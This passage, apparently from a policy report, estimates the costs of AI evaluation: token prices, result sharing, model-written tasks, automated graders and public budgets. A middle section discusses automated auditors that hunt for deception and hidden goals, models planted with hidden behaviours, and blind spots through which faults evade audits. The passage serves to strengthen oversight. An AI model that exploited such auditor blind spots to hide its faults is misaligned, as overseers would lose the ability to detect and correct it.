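The next table varies the token price but keeps the regression checks and expert review at $45,000. The lowest price corresponds to what AISI paid for attempts with a 50-million-token limit, and the highest to what the leaderboard's runs cost.

| Price per million tokens | Cost of the mixed plan | Share for expert review |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $55,000 | 54% |
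| $1 | $96,000 | 31% |
| $5 | $300,000 | 10% |
| $16 | $861,000 | 3% |

Whether the plan fits the budget therefore depends on the price. The largest expense is tokens at a price of $5, but people's time at $0.20. The scaffold also affects the cost. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison in which agent set-ups varied 33-fold in cost on identical tasks.

Covering arrays save more as the number of conditions grows. Direct tests cost about 8 times as much as an array with ten conditions, 27 times as much with 20 and 92 times as much with 40. These ratios don't depend on the price, because cheaper tokens reduce the cost of both methods by the same proportion. Covering all triples of 20 conditions would cost about $40,000 per task at a price of $5, so the evaluator couldn't afford it for all ten tasks. At $1, all ten would cost $79,000.

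Deep attempts also remain the fastest-growing part of the mixed plan at any fixed token price. Their cost would stay flat only if the price of the leading model's tokens fell by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9 every year.

### Sharing results

Evaluators could save money by sharing results instead of paying for the same runs again. Hugging Face describes a developer who pays for a suite, an academic group that repeats part of it, an auditor who pays a third time and a journalist who pays a fourth. If each bought all eight runs, together they would spend $144,000 on one set of results. By sharing, they could put $108,000 of that into new tests. The EvalEval Coalition has a common format for sharing results, Every Eval Ever, with converters for the logs of several popular testing programs.

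The Hugging Face article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening suites combined. That seems too optimistic for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves its cost per use, while Ndzomga's filter alone removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. But sharing results keeps the full set of tasks, so evaluators can use the records for more than ranking agents.

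Shared results apply only to the version tested. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Evaluators also need to run some tests independently to check the developer's results. And they can't publish everything, because detailed records of a successful attack could help criminals, and published tasks end up in training data.

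Even without these limits, sharing would provide only a one-time reduction in costs. If four groups split the cost of deep attempts equally, each would pay a quarter, but at the projected growth rates, each group's share would equal the original full cost after 9 to 13 months.

Another way to save is to stop an attempt once its outcome is clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts the result while the agent is still working and halts the attempt when confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three agent benchmarks, it substantially reduced steps and tokens without changing the rankings, even though it had not learned from the agents being tested. Such savings matter on long tasks. For example, running the most expensive model once through a benchmark of software problems with images cost more than $2,200.

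This method suits the fixed suite better than the deep attempts. A predictor trained on older agents may predict failure when an agent struggles for a long time, but deep attempts are meant to find the model that succeeds after 30 million tokens. A wrong prediction would cause the evaluator to miss that ability.

### AI systems that write tasks

AI systems could greatly reduce the cost of replacing a suite. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes the ACE experiment on mathematics, in which a model wrote 8,529 tasks. If experts took ten minutes to check each task, replacing the 982 leaderboard tasks with model-written ones would cost about $16,000 in expert time, compared with nearly $2 million at $2,000 per task. The saving would be much smaller for cyberattacks or laboratory work, where tasks take far longer to check.

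Automation can also introduce a model's mistakes into the test. In Afkanpour and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the capabilities, wrote the problems, solved them and checked the solutions. If it consistently got some piece of mathematics wrong, it could write a wrong answer, approve it, and mark a better model's correct answer as wrong. Having a different model check the solutions would help, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

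### AI systems that run audits

An automated auditor is a model that questions another model and looks for bad behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several that appeared in 2025. Anthropic used auditing agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release. In Petri, an auditor invents scenarios, simulates tool responses and holds long conversations with the model being tested. Bloom examines one kind of misbehaviour in depth.

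To measure how well auditors work, researchers need models with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an investigating agent that tries to identify the behaviour. The agent succeeded most often with tools that only questioned the model from outside and had a scaffold to organise the questioning. Tools that produced accurate guesses on their own didn't always help, because the agent didn't always use the guesses well. Evaluators therefore have to test an auditor together with its tools.

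AI systems have a mixed record in real use. They met Anthropic's goal for attacking its own safeguards, but METR often couldn't rely on them to read the Hugging Face records.

An auditor can also make a model look safer than it is by refusing its task. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors either refuse to play malicious users who want to cause a catastrophe or fail to obtain harmful work from the model under test. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 audits, the auditor refuses in 30, and the model misbehaves in seven of the other 70. That is 10% of the completed audits, but an evaluator who counted the refusals as passes would report 7%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of refusals.

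Shared blind spots are a harder problem, because repeating the audit doesn't remove them. Suppose an auditor finds hidden faults in 40% of audits. If it has a 40% chance of finding each fault, five independent audits will find a given fault 92% of the time. But if it always finds the same 40% of faults and misses the rest, five audits will still find only 40%. The second case is more likely when the auditor and the model it audits come from the same developer.

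An evaluator can check which case is closer to the truth by planting several faults in copies of the model, as AuditBench does, and running each audit more than once. If every run misses the same faults, the money should go to an auditor from another developer or to human testers. But planted faults can't show whether an auditor would miss faults that nobody imagined, so human testers should keep part of the exploration budget.

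### AI systems that grade

Grading is the easiest part to automate safely, because experts can measure the grader's mistakes and correct for them. Suppose a model grades 20,000 records and marks 4% as harmful. Experts check a random 600 and find that the grader wrongly marked 1% of them as harmful and missed no harmful ones, so the corrected estimate is 3%. Its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 from the experts' 600 grades alone. Without the grader, the experts would have to read about three times as many records to reach 0.4.

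The benefit disappears when the behaviour is rarer than the grader's mistakes. If only 0.1% of records are harmful, a grader that is wrong about 1% of records makes the corrected estimate less precise than the experts' grades alone. The grader is then more useful for choosing which records the experts should read. The experts should still check a random sample of the records it passed, since any shared blind spot would be there.

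### What institutes and developers spend

Public budgets for evaluation are growing much more slowly than the mixed plan's budget would, or not at all. The UK's science and technology department gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). This money covers all of AISI's work, including its research.

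The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need.

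If CAISI had no other costs, $10 million would pay for 33 of today's mixed plans. In two years, $20 million would pay for only 6 to 14.

Developers publish little about what they spend on evaluation. OpenAI gave METR roughly $400,000 in credits to investigate the July incident, which is more than the whole budget in this example. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI also pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research rather than tests of particular models.

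### Rules for setting the total

A government could require developers to spend a fixed share of training costs on evaluation. At 0.5%, a model that cost $60 million to train would get $300,000 of evaluation. The developer knows the training cost in advance, and an auditor can check it. But better training methods would make an equally dangerous model cheaper to train, which would shrink its evaluation budget.

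A developer can also train a model with less compute and let it use more when it runs. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much compute in use. Under the 0.5% rule, the evaluation budget would then fall to $30,000 while the deep attempts would need far more compute. The rule also fails for small models, which can cost more to test than to train.

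A budget set as a share of revenue would better track how widely people use a company's models. At 0.1%, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would pay $5 million a year, or $1 million for each of five major releases. But a new company with a powerful model might pay almost nothing, as might one that gave its models away or used them only internally. A revenue rule therefore needs a minimum payment for every model above some level of capability.

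Capability is the best guide to how much testing a model needs, because more capable models can do more harm and need longer attempts at each test task. But nobody can measure a new model's capability without testing it, and a developer that had to spend more on testing when its model scored higher would have a reason to test it poorly. A regulator could avoid this by setting the first budget from the previous model's results and the recent trend, then requiring more tests if the new model did better than expected.

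The most workable rule would probably use capability to decide which tests are compulsory and revenue to decide who pays for them. Developers would pay into a common fund for independent evaluators to spend. Sarma and colleagues likewise call for sustained investment in evaluation outside the leading developers. The evaluators could price the compulsory tests every year, as in the mixed plan, and Congress could use those prices to work out how much CAISI needs.
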